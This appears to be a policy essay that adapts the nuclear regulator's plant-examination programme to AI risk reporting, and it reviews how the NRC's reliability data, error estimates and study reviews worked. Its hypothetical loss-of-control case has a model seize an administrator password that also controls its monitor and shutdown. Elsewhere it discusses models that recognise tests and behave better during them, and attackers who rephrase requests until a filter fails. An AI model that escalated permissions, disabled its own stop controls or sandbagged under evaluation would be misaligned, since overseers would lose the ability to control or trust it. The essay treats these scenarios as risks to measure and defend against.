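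The guidance also required operators to discuss any sequence that fell below the core damage thresholds only because they assumed plant workers would intervene, if that assumption cut its frequency by more than a factor of ten. For example, an accident might damage the core five times in a million years if nobody intervened, but only once in 10 million years if somebody opened a jammed valve by hand. Under the rule, the operator had to describe the action, its complexity and the time workers would have. Without it, the operator could have left the accident out of the report because of the lower figure.

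The staff were rightly suspicious of such rescues, which operators had often justified by arguing that there would be enough time. The staff did not accept this argument on its own and expected a written procedure for every rescue that an analyst counted on.

### What to send in and what to keep

The NRC divided the documents into two tiers. Operators sent the agency a report of the results and kept the full analysis for as long as they held the licence, unless later work replaced it.

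The report had a standard table of contents with seven chapters: a summary, the operator's method, the routes to core damage, the response of the containment, the in-house team and its reviewers, improvements to the plant, and conclusions. The NRC staff said they did not expect a "five-volume risk analysis treatise" but wanted enough detail to judge how well the operator had done the job. An operator with a finished risk assessment could attach a short guide showing where the assessment dealt with each standard heading. The NRC pointed out this option in *Initiation of The Individual Plant Examination For Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1989), the notice that started the 60-day period for submitting plans. An AI regulator could offer the same option to companies that already write reports for California or the EU.

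The file that the operator kept had to meet a stricter standard, with enough detail for an independent expert to reproduce any part of the calculations. In its letter, the agency asked operators to submit the fault trees for the systems that contributed most to the risk, but in its later guidance it let them keep all the fault trees, provided that an auditor could see them on request.

Each operator also had to arrange an in-house review by people who had not produced the study. The report named the reviewers, listed their main comments and explained how the operator had addressed them. Someone with some involvement in the study could still review it if the company was confident of their objectivity, and a company could borrow reviewers from a neighbouring reactor. The printed comments are the valuable part because they show readers where the company's own engineers disagreed.

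Finally, the study had to describe the plant as it stood and as its staff ran it. The NRC recommended that engineers and risk analysts walk through the plant to check specific features, since drawings go out of date. For AI, the equivalent is to study the model with the settings, permissions and filters that people use, rather than an earlier version or one with stricter filters than customers get.

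### Two terms the NRC did not define

The NRC asked operators to search for vulnerabilities but did not define the term. One commenter thought operators should "identify" vulnerabilities, not "define" them. The staff kept the word "define" because they wanted to see the criterion each operator used.

In *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements*, a review by Sandia National Laboratories for the NRC, Camp found that only 20 per cent of plants explicitly declared a vulnerability. Yet most operators listed improvements to address problems they had not called vulnerabilities. These figures do not prove that anyone hid anything, since a sound plant can still benefit from a better procedure. But counting only the declared vulnerabilities would miss most of what the examinations achieved.

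An AI regulator would probably do better to avoid the word than to define it precisely. A precise definition would make the counts comparable, but it would also give companies a reason to arrange their analyses so that nothing quite met it. The regulator could instead ask each developer for two lists, one of the scenarios that meet fixed reporting tests and one of every change the company has made or decided to make. A company can list a change without admitting that its product was dangerous.

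The other undefined term was "core damage". Someone asked the NRC staff whether it meant melted fuel, damage to the cladding (the metal tubes that hold the fuel) or a breach of the limits in the agency's emergency cooling rule. The staff answered that any of these definitions was acceptable. Cladding can fail before the fuel melts, so an operator that counted cladding damage could report a higher core damage frequency than an identical plant that counted only melting. The choice may have made little difference in most accident sequences, because a core that has lost its cooling will often go on to melt, but nobody could tell from the reported totals alone.

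This looseness was tolerable because all three definitions describe stages of the same physical process. AI has no such process. If one company counts a harmful answer and another counts an actual attack, their results have almost nothing in common, even if both call the outcome "catastrophic misuse".

### Why an AI study must include deliberate attacks

According to the NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program*, its synthesis of the second round, operators did not consider sabotage or terrorism. The scope did include accidents caused by people, such as aircraft impacts, pipeline accidents and explosions at nearby industrial or military sites, but operators did not have to consider a deliberate plane crash.

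Sabotage is hard to include partly because nobody can give a reliable frequency for attacks that depend on a person's decision. An earlier NRC document on sabotage describes a study that left out official threat assessments because they contained no information on frequency. The analysts could still compare changes in a plant's design and operation by their effect on its ability to avoid core damage.

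The exclusion did less harm to the nuclear studies than one might expect, because reactor operators had separate security rules and a plant that can survive a fire has some protection against an arsonist. The NRC also linked accidents and sabotage in its advice on decay heat, suggesting that operators consider whether a single fire, flood or act of insider sabotage could disable several backup systems at once.

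AI developers cannot rely on that overlap. The EU Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three usually involve a person who wants to do harm, so a study that considered only accidents would omit most of what signatories must assess.

Attackers also undermine the usual reasoning about safeguards because, unlike earthquakes, they search for weaknesses. A person trying to get past a filter can keep rephrasing the request until something works, then share the successful wording with others. The filter's failure rate on ordinary customers' requests is a poor guide to how it will perform against that person. The study must therefore cover what a determined attacker could do, even if nobody can say how often one will try.

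### A common list of scenarios and end states

The Code's four risks make a reasonable fixed list because companies that do business in the EU already know them. The Code also expects companies to look for other risks, and an AI scheme should keep that duty for the same reason that the NRC asked operators about hazards specific to their own sites.

Each class of scenario then needs an end state. Core damage worked well as one because it leaves physical evidence and happens before the public is harmed. "Mass casualties" would come too late, and "dangerous capability" is not an event. The following end states occur early enough that the worst can still be prevented, and are definite enough for an investigator to check. The numbers are only a starting point for a regulator to revise.

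| Scenario class | End state | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | With its safeguards on, the model gives a complete answer to a task on the regulator's confidential list | Logs that specialists have graded |
| Cyber offence | The model gains access to a computer system without its owner's permission | Logs from the model and the affected system |
| Loss of control | The model acts outside its written permissions for more than an hour, or a copy of it leaves the company's control | Records of permissions and network traffic |
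| Harmful manipulation | Linked accounts use the model to send deceptive messages to more than 100,000 people | Account records and data from the platforms that carried the messages |
| Any other serious risk | An event that the company names in advance | Whatever record the event would leave |

The cyber end state is deliberately broad. A break-in to an unimportant server counts, just as core damage counts in a nuclear study even if the containment holds. The manipulation end state is the weakest of the end states, because a developer can see what its model writes but often can't tell who reads it. A regulator might have to drop the 100,000 figure and count messages sent instead.

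For each class, the developer should consider four starting points: an outside user, an employee, a thief with a copy of the model, and the model itself. It should also cover internal use as well as public release, since staff may use a model months before its release and may give it wider permissions and fewer filters than the customer version has.

Every developer should also have to examine one particular function, as reactor operators did with decay heat removal. The best candidate is the ability to stop a running model. All four risks become worse if the company cannot do this quickly, and whether it can will depend on its equipment and staffing. The developer should explain how its staff would notice a problem, who may order a shutdown, how long the shutdown would take and which other systems it depends on. It should do this even if its policy says it can stop the model at any time.

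### Reporting tests that need no probabilities

The nuclear thresholds depend on frequencies, which AI developers mostly do not have. (The next section considers what they could estimate.) The second round of plant examinations offers alternatives. Chen and colleagues let operators begin their study of floods and high winds by checking the plant against design criteria from 1975. If the plant did not meet them, the operator could calculate a frequency or work out how bad the worst plausible case would be. In the margin method for earthquakes, the reference shock for most plants had a peak acceleration of 0.3 or 0.5 times that of gravity. Even operators that chose a full PRA for earthquakes were to focus on ranking the sequences rather than on their absolute frequencies.

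An AI developer could apply five yes-or-no tests and report any sequence that meets at least one:

1. With the safeguards off, the model can complete every step that the company is able to test safely.
2. A single failure would lead to the end state, including the failure of something that several safeguards share.
3. The company would otherwise dismiss the sequence because it expects a person to notice and intervene.
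4. One of the safeguards in the sequence has failed in a test or in use during the past year.
5. An engineer who worked on the study, or an in-house reviewer, considers the sequence important.

The third test adapts the NRC's rule about rescues by plant workers. It is easy to claim that "a human will review it", so a developer that relies on a reviewer should have to show that the reviewer has a written procedure, enough time and the authority to act.

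The result of the first test depends on how hard the company tries, so the regulator should set a minimum number of hours of expert testing and specify which tools testers may use. The second test treats strong and weak safeguards alike, so a sequence with two weak safeguards could pass it. The first and fourth tests would catch many of those cases, but not all. Companies could also exaggerate how independent their safeguards are, so the report should include a dependency matrix like the one that operators submitted.

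Here too, a company could split one attack into dozens of variants until each appeared to have an extra safeguard. The regulator should require companies to group sequences that get past the same safeguards, and cap the report at perhaps 50 groups. As in the nuclear scheme, meeting a test would only create a duty to report.

### A model submission

Consider an invented developer called Corvane. It sells a model, C4, through an online service, and its engineers use a less restricted version to write the company's own software. On one page, its submission might look like this:

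| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | C4 as customers and staff used it on 1 June |
| Authors and reviewers | Six engineers from the C4 team wrote the study; two security engineers from another team reviewed it |
| Weapons | Nothing to report. With every safeguard off, C4 failed all the restricted tasks in 200 hours of expert testing |
| Cyber offence | A customer directs C4 to break into another company's server at night. The monitor raises an alert, but nobody is on duty. Tests 1 and 3 |
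| Loss of control | An internal copy of C4 finds an administrator's password and gives itself wider permissions. The same password controls the monitor. Test 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | A customer uses 500 linked accounts to send false voting instructions. Account checks missed a similar trial group in March. Tests 1 and 4 |
| Other risks | None found; the retained file lists those considered |
| Stopping the model | 12 minutes by day and three hours at night. Staff need the administrator's password |
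| Changes | Night staff from 1 September; a separate password for the stop command from 1 October. Corvane rejected identity checks for every customer as too expensive and will instead approve bulk messaging by hand |
| Disagreement | The reviewers considered 200 hours too few to rule out weapons risks. Corvane will repeat the tests with outside specialists by 1 December |
| Retained file | Test logs, safeguard settings, the dependency matrix and a working copy of C4 |

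The most important finding, drawn from two of the entries together, is that Corvane might be unable to stop C4 in the loss-of-control sequence. Staff need the administrator's password to stop C4, but in that sequence C4 already has the password and could change it. The 12-minute figure therefore can't be relied on in the case where the company would most need it. The night-time break-in sequence also depends on the stop command. A separate password would cost little and help in both sequences, which fits the NRC's advice that strengthening shared systems is often the best value.

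The weapons entry shows why a company must explain an empty result. If the entry did not state the hours spent searching, readers could not tell a careful search from a quick one, and the reviewers would have no figure to object to.

Corvane can keep the submission short because the evidence stays in the retained file. That file should meet the NRC's standard of letting an independent expert reproduce the results. This is demanding for AI because the expert would need the same version of the model with the same safeguards, so Corvane must preserve both after moving on to a newer product. The file would also hold transcripts that could help somebody build a weapon. The regulator should read those at the company's premises instead of collecting copies from every developer in one place.

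### Where existing studies do not line up

Leading developers already publish much of what this format requires. Their reports describe tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and sometimes the views of outside evaluators. But each company follows its own framework, and documents from 2025 show two places where a reader could not compare the companies' results.

Developers differ on whether to include harmful manipulation in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it formally tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A reader could look up DeepMind's threshold for this risk but would find no counterpart in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's decision may be defensible, since it preferred to handle persuasion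 through other policies, but it leaves a gap in any comparison of the frameworks.

The companies also used different measures for loss of control. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement. Roughly, a model reaches that level when it helps the company's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. In its pilot report on sabotage, published in October 2025, Anthropic instead assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act against the company's wishes in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged that risk to be very low but not zero.

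OpenAI's result concerns what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's also depends on how the model tends to behave and whether the company's safeguards would stop it. Neither result can be converted into the other, because a very capable model may be well behaved and a less capable one may cause trouble if nobody is watching it. Companies revise their frameworks often, so these differences may not last, but others will replace them as long as each company chooses its own end states. Under the format proposed here, both companies would have to report whether a model could act outside its permissions for an hour before anyone stopped it.

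## Estimating likelihoods without reliability data

The reporting tests proposed for AI developers don't require probabilities, but a regulator with a list of dangerous sequences will still want to know which ones matter most, and that requires estimating how likely each one is. Nuclear analysts could do much of this by counting failures, which AI developers mostly can't do. The nuclear estimates were also less reliable than they appeared.

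### Where the nuclear figures came from

A single plant rarely has enough failures to estimate a rate from, so analysts pool the records of many plants. The NRC, for example, collected data on losses of outside power at American plants from 1986 to 2004 and sorted them by whether the cause was the plant itself, its switchyard, the wider grid or the weather. The losses had become much rarer while reactors were running, but they lasted longer. An analyst using older records would have overestimated how often outside power fails and underestimated how long the batteries have to last.

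Analysts then adjust the pooled figure to fit the plant. Suppose that emergency generators across the industry fail once in 200 starts, and an analyst gives this record the same weight as 200 starts at her own plant. The plant's generators have failed three times in 100 starts. Her combined estimate is four failures in 300 starts, or 1.3 per cent, which lies between the industry's 0.5 per cent and the plant's 3 per cent. This is a simple case of Bayesian updating, which revises an estimate as evidence arrives. The weight of 200 is a judgement, but it matters less as the plant records more starts.

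Human error rates are harder to estimate because nobody logs the times a worker could have made a mistake and didn't. Analysts need rates for mistakes made before an accident, such as leaving a valve shut after maintenance, and for mistakes made in response to one. A standard handbook of error rates dates from 1983, and the NRC has since searched the research literature for data to use in its current method.

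An assumption about what people will do can greatly change a risk estimate. In the 1990s, Lochbaum and another engineer raised concerns about the spent fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and the NRC commissioned a risk analysis. The analysts assumed that workers would start restoring cooling as soon as the water reached 125°F. Lochbaum, who was a party to the dispute, says that workers had no instruments to read the temperature and that the NRC kept the assumption anyway, which made the calculated probability at least ten times lower. The proposed reporting test on human intervention is meant to expose this kind of assumption.

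### Faults that the records missed

Lochbaum's 2000 critique also argued that the models accounted for broken equipment and workers' mistakes but not for bad design. An NRC office had documented 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. In January 1999 the agency's head of research, Ashok Thadani, told its chairman that risk assessments did not deal with design failures and that this was a recognised weakness. He explained that a design error isn't random, because a plant either has one or does not.

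The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied to Lochbaum in an October 2000 letter, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*. The committee objected that a raw count of errors is misleading without their effects on safety. It cited a study in which about 8 per cent of design violations had some safety significance in 1990, and only about 1 per cent in 1998. This is a good objection to the count, but a weaker defence of leaving design errors out of the models. If 8 per cent of the 3,540 errors had mattered, there would have been about 280 significant ones in a decade, and the models assumed there were none.

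Thadani's distinction matters even more for AI. When a pump wears out, the pump next to it usually keeps running. But a prompt that gets past a model's refusals will probably work on every copy, because the fault lies in their shared training. Most failures of AI models are design errors in this sense. An analyst can still assign a probability to an undiscovered fault to express her uncertainty, but she can't get that probability by counting breakdowns.

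The models also neglected ageing. Machines tend to fail often when new, rarely in mid-life and often again as parts wear out, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. In a 1998 training course, the NRC told its managers that most risk assessments took their failure rates from the flat middle of the curve. Lochbaum recalled a pipe in a Virginia plant that eroded until it burst in 1986, killing four workers. The committee conceded that the models generally leave out ageing, but argued that inspections keep failure rates close to the assumed ones.

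That defence is reasonable for equipment that the same company inspects for decades. But an AI model that lasts only months may never get past the early part of the curve, when users are still discovering its faults.

### How much of the risk comes from people

Lochbaum's most striking evidence came from the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, which had examined 20 recent events at nuclear plants for the NRC. On average, human performance accounted for more than 90 per cent of the increase in the probability of core damage that an event caused. In the plants' own risk assessments, it accounted for only 5 to 8 per cent of the risk.

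The laboratory's final report, the NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002), gives an average of 62 per cent. The drop from the earlier figure seems to depend on which events are included in the average. The team reviewed 48 events, set aside 11 in which people had played no part, and calculated a human share for 23 of the rest. Those 23 shares average 92 per cent, and counting the 11 excluded events as zeros lowers the average to 62.

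Neither average is comparable with the 5 to 8 per cent. The team had chosen well-documented events in which human performance was likely to be noteworthy, and acknowledged that this skewed the result. It also counted a component's failure as 100 per cent human if poor maintenance, a weak procedure or an ignored industry warning had influenced it. The plants' models, by contrast, counted much of the bad maintenance in the failure rates of pumps and valves instead of under human error.

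The review is more convincing on how errors combine. The team found 270 errors in 37 events, and about four in five were latent, meaning that they had gone unnoticed until the event. At the Robinson plant in 1992, workers failed to clear debris from a safety system and others failed to check that it was clean. These lapses disabled two of the three sets of emergency injection pumps and made the third more likely to fail.

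The committee does not mention the Idaho figures in its letter. It accepts that human error is one of the larger uncertainties in the models and that some plant examinations made very optimistic assumptions about it, but says NRC reviewers identified those assumptions immediately. The committee adds that many experts think the models give operators too little credit. The Idaho team's evidence gives this view some support, since operating crews had brought every event in the study under control.

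### What testing alone can show

An AI developer can run a model thousands of times a day, so it might hope to make up for missing records with tests. Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05:

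(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred clean trials therefore support a claim that the safeguard fails no more than once in 100 attempts. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if the safeguard fails once. An expert who spent one minute judging each of the three million results would need 50,000 hours, about six times the NRC's estimate for an entire plant examination. Software could judge the results instead, but if it missed half of the real failures, the developer would need twice as many trials.

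Even a one-in-a-million chance that a hostile attempt succeeds may be too high. If a service faces a million such attempts a year, one will succeed on average.

Reactor operators couldn't confirm such figures by testing either. Lochbaum describes a backup system that shuts down boiling water reactors by injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid. The owner of the Susquehanna plant calculated that it would fail once in 16,666 demands. Confirming this would take about 50,000 tests without a failure, and the 35 American reactors with the system, testing it every quarter, would need more than 350 years to complete them. Between 1996 and 1998, operators reported that the system was out of action at three plants, including Susquehanna. At the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan, it had been useless for at least 13 years before anyone found the severed pipe. These reports make the owner's figure hard to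 believe, though three selected cases can't establish a failure rate.

The owner reached such a low figure by calculation. AI developers could do the same with three safeguards. If each passes 300 trials without a failure, multiplying the three limits of one in 100 gives a combined failure rate of one in a million after only 900 trials. But if one attacker in 1,000 has a stolen password that switches off all three, the true rate is at least one in 1,000. Even if the trials included such attackers in the right proportion, a set of 300 would include no such attacker about three times in four.

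### Why the trials count for less than they seem

The 3/*n* rule requires independent trials, but tests of AI models are seldom independent. A tester may write 30 harmful requests and have software reword each one 100 times. If all the rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, the 3,000 trials count as only 30, and the upper limit rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 10. In practice, the results are less closely correlated, so the limit lies between these two figures. To estimate it, the developer would have to measure the correlation.

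Real use also differs from testing, and the calculated limit applies only to requests like those in the test. If a filter lets through one hostile request in 1,000, somebody who makes 1,000 varied attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and a person who learns from each refusal should do better. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the research organisation SaferAI, adds that laboratory results are unlikely to settle how a model behaves in other environments or when it interacts with other models.

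The problem is worse if the model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does. Suppose that it recognises a fraction *r* of the trials and never misbehaves in those. Only the remaining trials provide evidence about its behaviour when it believes the situation is real, so the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/[(1 − *r*)*n*].

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, the limit is ten times higher. If it recognises them all, even a long clean record provides no evidence about real use. The developer usually doesn't know *r*, and a model that hides that it recognises tests would make *r* hard to measure.

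| Clean trials | Independent, realistic trials | Groups of 100 that succeed or fail together | Model recognises 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Finally, trials of an old model cannot count in full towards a new one, because the new model may fail in different cases. The developer might count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If the old model completed three million trials without a failure, a weight of 1 per cent would make them equivalent to 30,000 trials of the new model, enough to claim a failure rate below one in 10,000. But the right weight could as easily be 10 per cent or zero, and the developer has few past releases from which to estimate it. Changing the filters or adding tools raises the same problem, even if the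 model stays the same.

Testing is still useful for finding faults, though it is much worse at proving that they are rare. A single failure proves that a weakness exists, and 300 varied attacks by skilled people may find more weaknesses than three million routine ones.

### Bands instead of single figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, a 2025 proposal from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, starts from the problem that AI systems have no usable failure rates. An engineer can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts this way. Further training can also change how the whole network makes decisions, and an AI system may fail in new ways that are missing from its assessors' diagrams.

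Under the framework, assessors therefore place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as ones spanning a factor of ten, instead of choosing exact figures. They start from a list of aspects of the model, including its capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm. They break complicated scenarios into steps, compare those steps with reference scales, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

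Bands express uncertainty better than a single figure does, but they widen quickly when an analyst multiplies them. Corvane, the invented developer, might estimate the risk that a customer uses its model C4 for a night-time break-in like this:

| Step | Low | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 100 | Account records and judgement |
| Chance that an attempt gets past C4's refusals | 1% | 10% | Tests by hired attackers |
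| Chance that Corvane's staff fail to stop it in time | 10% | 100% | Timed drills |
| Chance that the target's own defences fail | 1% | 10% | Judgement of outside specialists |

Each band covers a factor of ten, which seems modest for quantities this uncertain. Multiplying the low figures gives one break-in every 10,000 years, and multiplying the high figures gives one every year.

The true frequency is unlikely to lie at either extreme, since all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each true value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the central 90 per cent of results runs from about once in 900 years to once in 11 years, which is still a factor of about 80. The errors are likely to be correlated, which would widen this range, because an engineer who is too optimistic about one of Corvane's safeguards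 will probably be too optimistic about the others.

### Expert judgement and Bayesian networks

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as the combination of building scenarios that link a source of danger to a harm and then estimating the likelihood and severity of each scenario. They complain that public risk estimates for AI are largely limited to measuring what models can do. A high score on hacking exercises is only an input to a risk model, because it doesn't show how many people will try to use the skill, whom they will attack or how much damage they will cause.

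Touzet and colleagues cite 2025 studies of cyber misuse and 2024 and 2025 studies of biological threats. They call these studies helpful but find that they tend to focus on one kind of risk and usually do not follow the whole chain from danger to harm. A developer that borrowed an estimate from one of them would often have to fill in the missing steps itself, and those steps could easily be the most uncertain ones.

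Touzet and colleagues recommend structured expert judgement to fill such gaps. In a typical exercise, a facilitator asks each expert for a best estimate and a range. The facilitator also asks questions with known answers, and gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they claim. The experts may then read one another's reasons and revise their answers. This is clearly better than just asking the most senior person. But an expert who judges last year's cyber attacks well may not judge an unprecedented one well, and many of the people who know a model best work for the company that sells it.

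The method of averaging can matter more than the choice of experts. Suppose three experts put the chance of an event at one in 10, one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The ordinary average is about one in 30, which comes almost entirely from the highest estimate. The geometric average, the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, is one in 1,000. A company could report either average and truthfully say that it had consulted three experts, so its report should include each expert's estimate.

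Bayesian networks can account for safeguards that fail together. An analyst draws a diagram of events, with arrows from causes to effects, and gives each event a probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose that one attacker in 100 has a stolen password that disables both a filter and a monitor, and that otherwise each fails independently once in 50 attempts. The chance that the monitor fails is about 3 per cent. Once staff learn that the filter has failed, the network's estimate of the chance that the monitor has failed too rises to 35 per cent, because a stolen password has become a likely explanation. An analyst who used a separate failure rate for each safeguard would still estimate 3 per cent.

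Modelling dependence is valuable because published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook it, as Touzet and colleagues point out. But a network needs a lot of numbers. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32 probabilities, and for AI most of them would have to come from judgement. The diagram may be more useful than the figures, since drawing it makes an engineer ask what the filter and the monitor have in common.

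Better methods may eventually narrow the ranges, but the field is far from agreeing on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the pace of technical change. Part of its list of open problems covers severity and likelihood.

### Which uses survive

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* makes the best case for numerical estimates. Safety claims depend on assumptions about how a model and its safeguards behave, and nobody can check those assumptions if the company doesn't write them down. An estimate that staff will stop nine break-ins out of ten can be tested with drills, which makes it easier to dispute than a claim that the risk is low.

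Critics of estimating likelihoods without reliability data object that people can mistake a guess for a measurement when it is expressed as a number. Stephen Hanauer of the NRC said in 1975, "You can make probabilistic numbers prove anything." Lochbaum quotes him with approval and argues that flawed assumptions made the plants' estimated core damage frequencies misleadingly low. The advisory committee replied that the risk assessments were still the best available account of the dangers, and that an analyst can sometimes learn something important from an imperfect one.

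Both sides are right about different uses of these studies. Two remarks from 1983, which Lochbaum also quotes, distinguish those uses in about the right way. Myer Bender of the NRC said that the probabilities involved too much subjective judgement for anyone to trust them as absolute measurements. Robert Bernero, also of the NRC, complained that the nuclear industry had become preoccupied with comparing risk estimates with safety goals and had neglected practical uses of the same studies, which had anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island.

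Finding weak points is the safest of those practical uses because it depends mainly on the diagram of what can go wrong. The committee observed that a nuclear risk assessment considers thousands of accident sequences but that relatively few account for most of the risk. It credited such analysis with safety improvements such as starting a plant's backup water supply automatically. An AI developer can likewise discover that one password controls three safeguards before estimating how often passwords leak.

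Within limits, Corvane can also rank fixes without knowing how often break-ins succeed. Suppose its staff fail to stop half of all break-ins in drills, and night cover would reduce this to one in ten. The frequency of successful break-ins would fall by a factor of five, whether customers make 10 serious attempts a year or 100, because the number of attempts is the same before and after the change. Retraining C4 so that half as many attacks get past its refusals would only halve the frequency. If the costs are similar, Corvane should hire the night staff first, even though it doesn't know the overall frequency to within a factor of 80.

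The unknown figures cancel only when both fixes act on the same sequence. If Corvane has to choose between preventing break-ins and preventing help with biological weapons, the unknown figures differ on each side, and the two ranges may overlap almost completely. The company should then admit that it can't rank the two by likelihood and decide on other grounds, such as the severity of the outcome or the cost of fixing each weakness.

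Without reliability data, likelihood estimates are too uncertain to compare with an absolute limit. Touzet and colleagues suggest, as one option, that regulators compare developers' results with a predetermined risk tolerance before certifying a model for deployment. But if the limit for Corvane's sequence were one break-in every 100 years, the company could defend an estimate of one every 300 years and a critic could defend one every 30 from the same evidence, so the regulator would be choosing between two sets of assumptions.

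A regulator could still use a limit to block models but not to approve them. It might reasonably block a model if the developer's own risk estimate is unacceptable even on optimistic assumptions. But any limit would make developers less candid, and the NRC set no pass mark because it wanted candour. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't be able to justify removing a safeguard by showing that the calculated risk stays below some limit.

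Touzet and colleagues offer a better basis for firm rules. They compare five industries, all of which combine probabilities with fixed requirements. They doubt that today's opaque AI models allow strong guarantees about how they will behave, but a regulator can still set fixed requirements for the developer. For example, it could require staff to be able to stop a running model within 15 minutes at any hour, and check this by timing them.

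## Reviewing each developer's study

Most claims in a risk study take far more work to check than compliance with a 15-minute shutdown rule, which a regulator can time. The NRC had to decide how much of that work to do for every plant in the country, and it mostly checked whether each operator had searched for weaknesses in a sensible way. Outside reviewers have already examined a few AI risk studies more closely than that, but the developer invited them and could have stopped them from publishing.

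### From submission to staff letter

The procedure is easiest to follow in the second round, which covered earthquakes, fires and other external events. The NRC received 70 submissions, and reviewers first read each one without the supporting file, which the operator kept. According to the NRC's synthesis of the round, reviewers could then send written questions or arrange a conference call, but they generally asked only about points that might change the findings.

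Contractors did much of the reading. Two national laboratories, Brookhaven and Sandia, and the company Energy Research wrote the technical reports on earthquakes and fires, according to the NRC tables that accompany the synthesis. Each report described the study's strengths and weaknesses. NRC staff then wrote their own evaluation of whether the study had met the intent of the agency's letter, and sent both documents to the operator. A senior board of NRC staff and contractors oversaw the reviews and looked for mistakes that could hide a weakness.

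If the reviewers still couldn't decide, or if a plant reported an unusually high or low risk, they moved to a second step. They visited the plant, read the supporting documents, interviewed staff and walked through the buildings. They did this for four plants.

The first round produced similar paperwork. An NRC contractor described its work on human error at the Calvert Cliffs plant as a "documentation-only review". NRC staff concluded that one study, submitted in April 1992, met the letter's intent. They accepted another utility's June 1993 study together with a letter the utility sent almost 17 months later. They told another operator that inconsistencies in its method left them unable to reach a conclusion.

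### Two fire studies that the operators revised

Quad Cities, a two-reactor plant in Illinois, submitted a study that put the core damage frequency from fires alone at 5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or one accident every 200 years at a single reactor, because of a possible fire in the turbine building. Alan Rubin, who managed the review programme, described what followed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee, in a meeting transcribed in *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2001). After many discussions and fire inspections, the operator redid the whole fire analysis, and staff and contractors visited the plant to check it. Rubin considered the first version far too pessimistic and thought the new one was very good.

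After this episode, reviewers knew to ask whether other operators had considered safety cables that ran through their turbine buildings. When they questioned one operator that had reported no vulnerability there, the operator found one and made changes.

Susquehanna's operator initially estimated that fires would damage the core about once in a billion reactor-years. After a site visit, it raised the estimate roughly a hundredfold and improved some procedures. Rubin said the new figure was still on the low side, but the staff were satisfied that the operator had identified the areas that mattered most.

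This work was slow. Each review took about two years and involved at least one round of questions, often two. The senior board met at least two dozen times. Ten years after the NRC asked for the studies, Rubin was presenting a draft of the synthesis.

### What a reading of the documents misses

Reviewers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judged only whether the operators' methods, assumptions and results looked reasonable. The NRC stated that they "did not attempt to validate or verify" the results. At the 2001 NRC meeting, Dana Powers, a committee member, asked whether the review meant looking at the index to see if the operator had covered the right topics. Rubin said it did, but that the staff had also asked about inconsistent figures and obtained sample calculations from some plants. John Lehner of Brookhaven said that validation would have needed a deeper review, perhaps repeating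 selected calculations.

This kind of reading catches missing topics, contradictions and outlandish results, but it usually misses a wrong number that looks ordinary. Reviewers visited Quad Cities and Susquehanna because the plants' estimates were extreme. If an equally large error by Susquehanna's operator had produced a typical result, the reviewers probably would not have visited.

Powers also challenged a sentence in the staff's draft that said simplified estimates of how strong an earthquake equipment could survive "may have obscured" the main sources of risk. Since one aim of the programme was to find those sources, he did not see how the staff could say that the studies had succeeded. Lehner conceded that the sentence might be too strong. Some operators had also represented a group of sturdy components with a single stand-in. If the stand-in dominated the risk, nobody could tell which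 component to strengthen. The reviewers recorded this as a weakness but did not require a new analysis, because the NRC had approved the method.

The staff concluded that every study they finished reviewing had met the programme's intent. Powers called the programme's aims "a pretty easy set of requirements to meet". Easy requirements were tolerable while the studies served only to find cheap fixes, but an operator that later used its study's figures to justify fewer inspections would be relying on calculations that the NRC had mostly not checked.

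### Standards, peer review and the NRC's own models

The industry filled part of this gap with written standards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published one for PRAs of internal events in 2002. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) was writing standards for external hazards, and the two societies later combined their work. The ASME/ANS standard sets requirements for each stage of a PRA, including how to search for starting events, and grades those requirements by how detailed and plant-specific the work must be.

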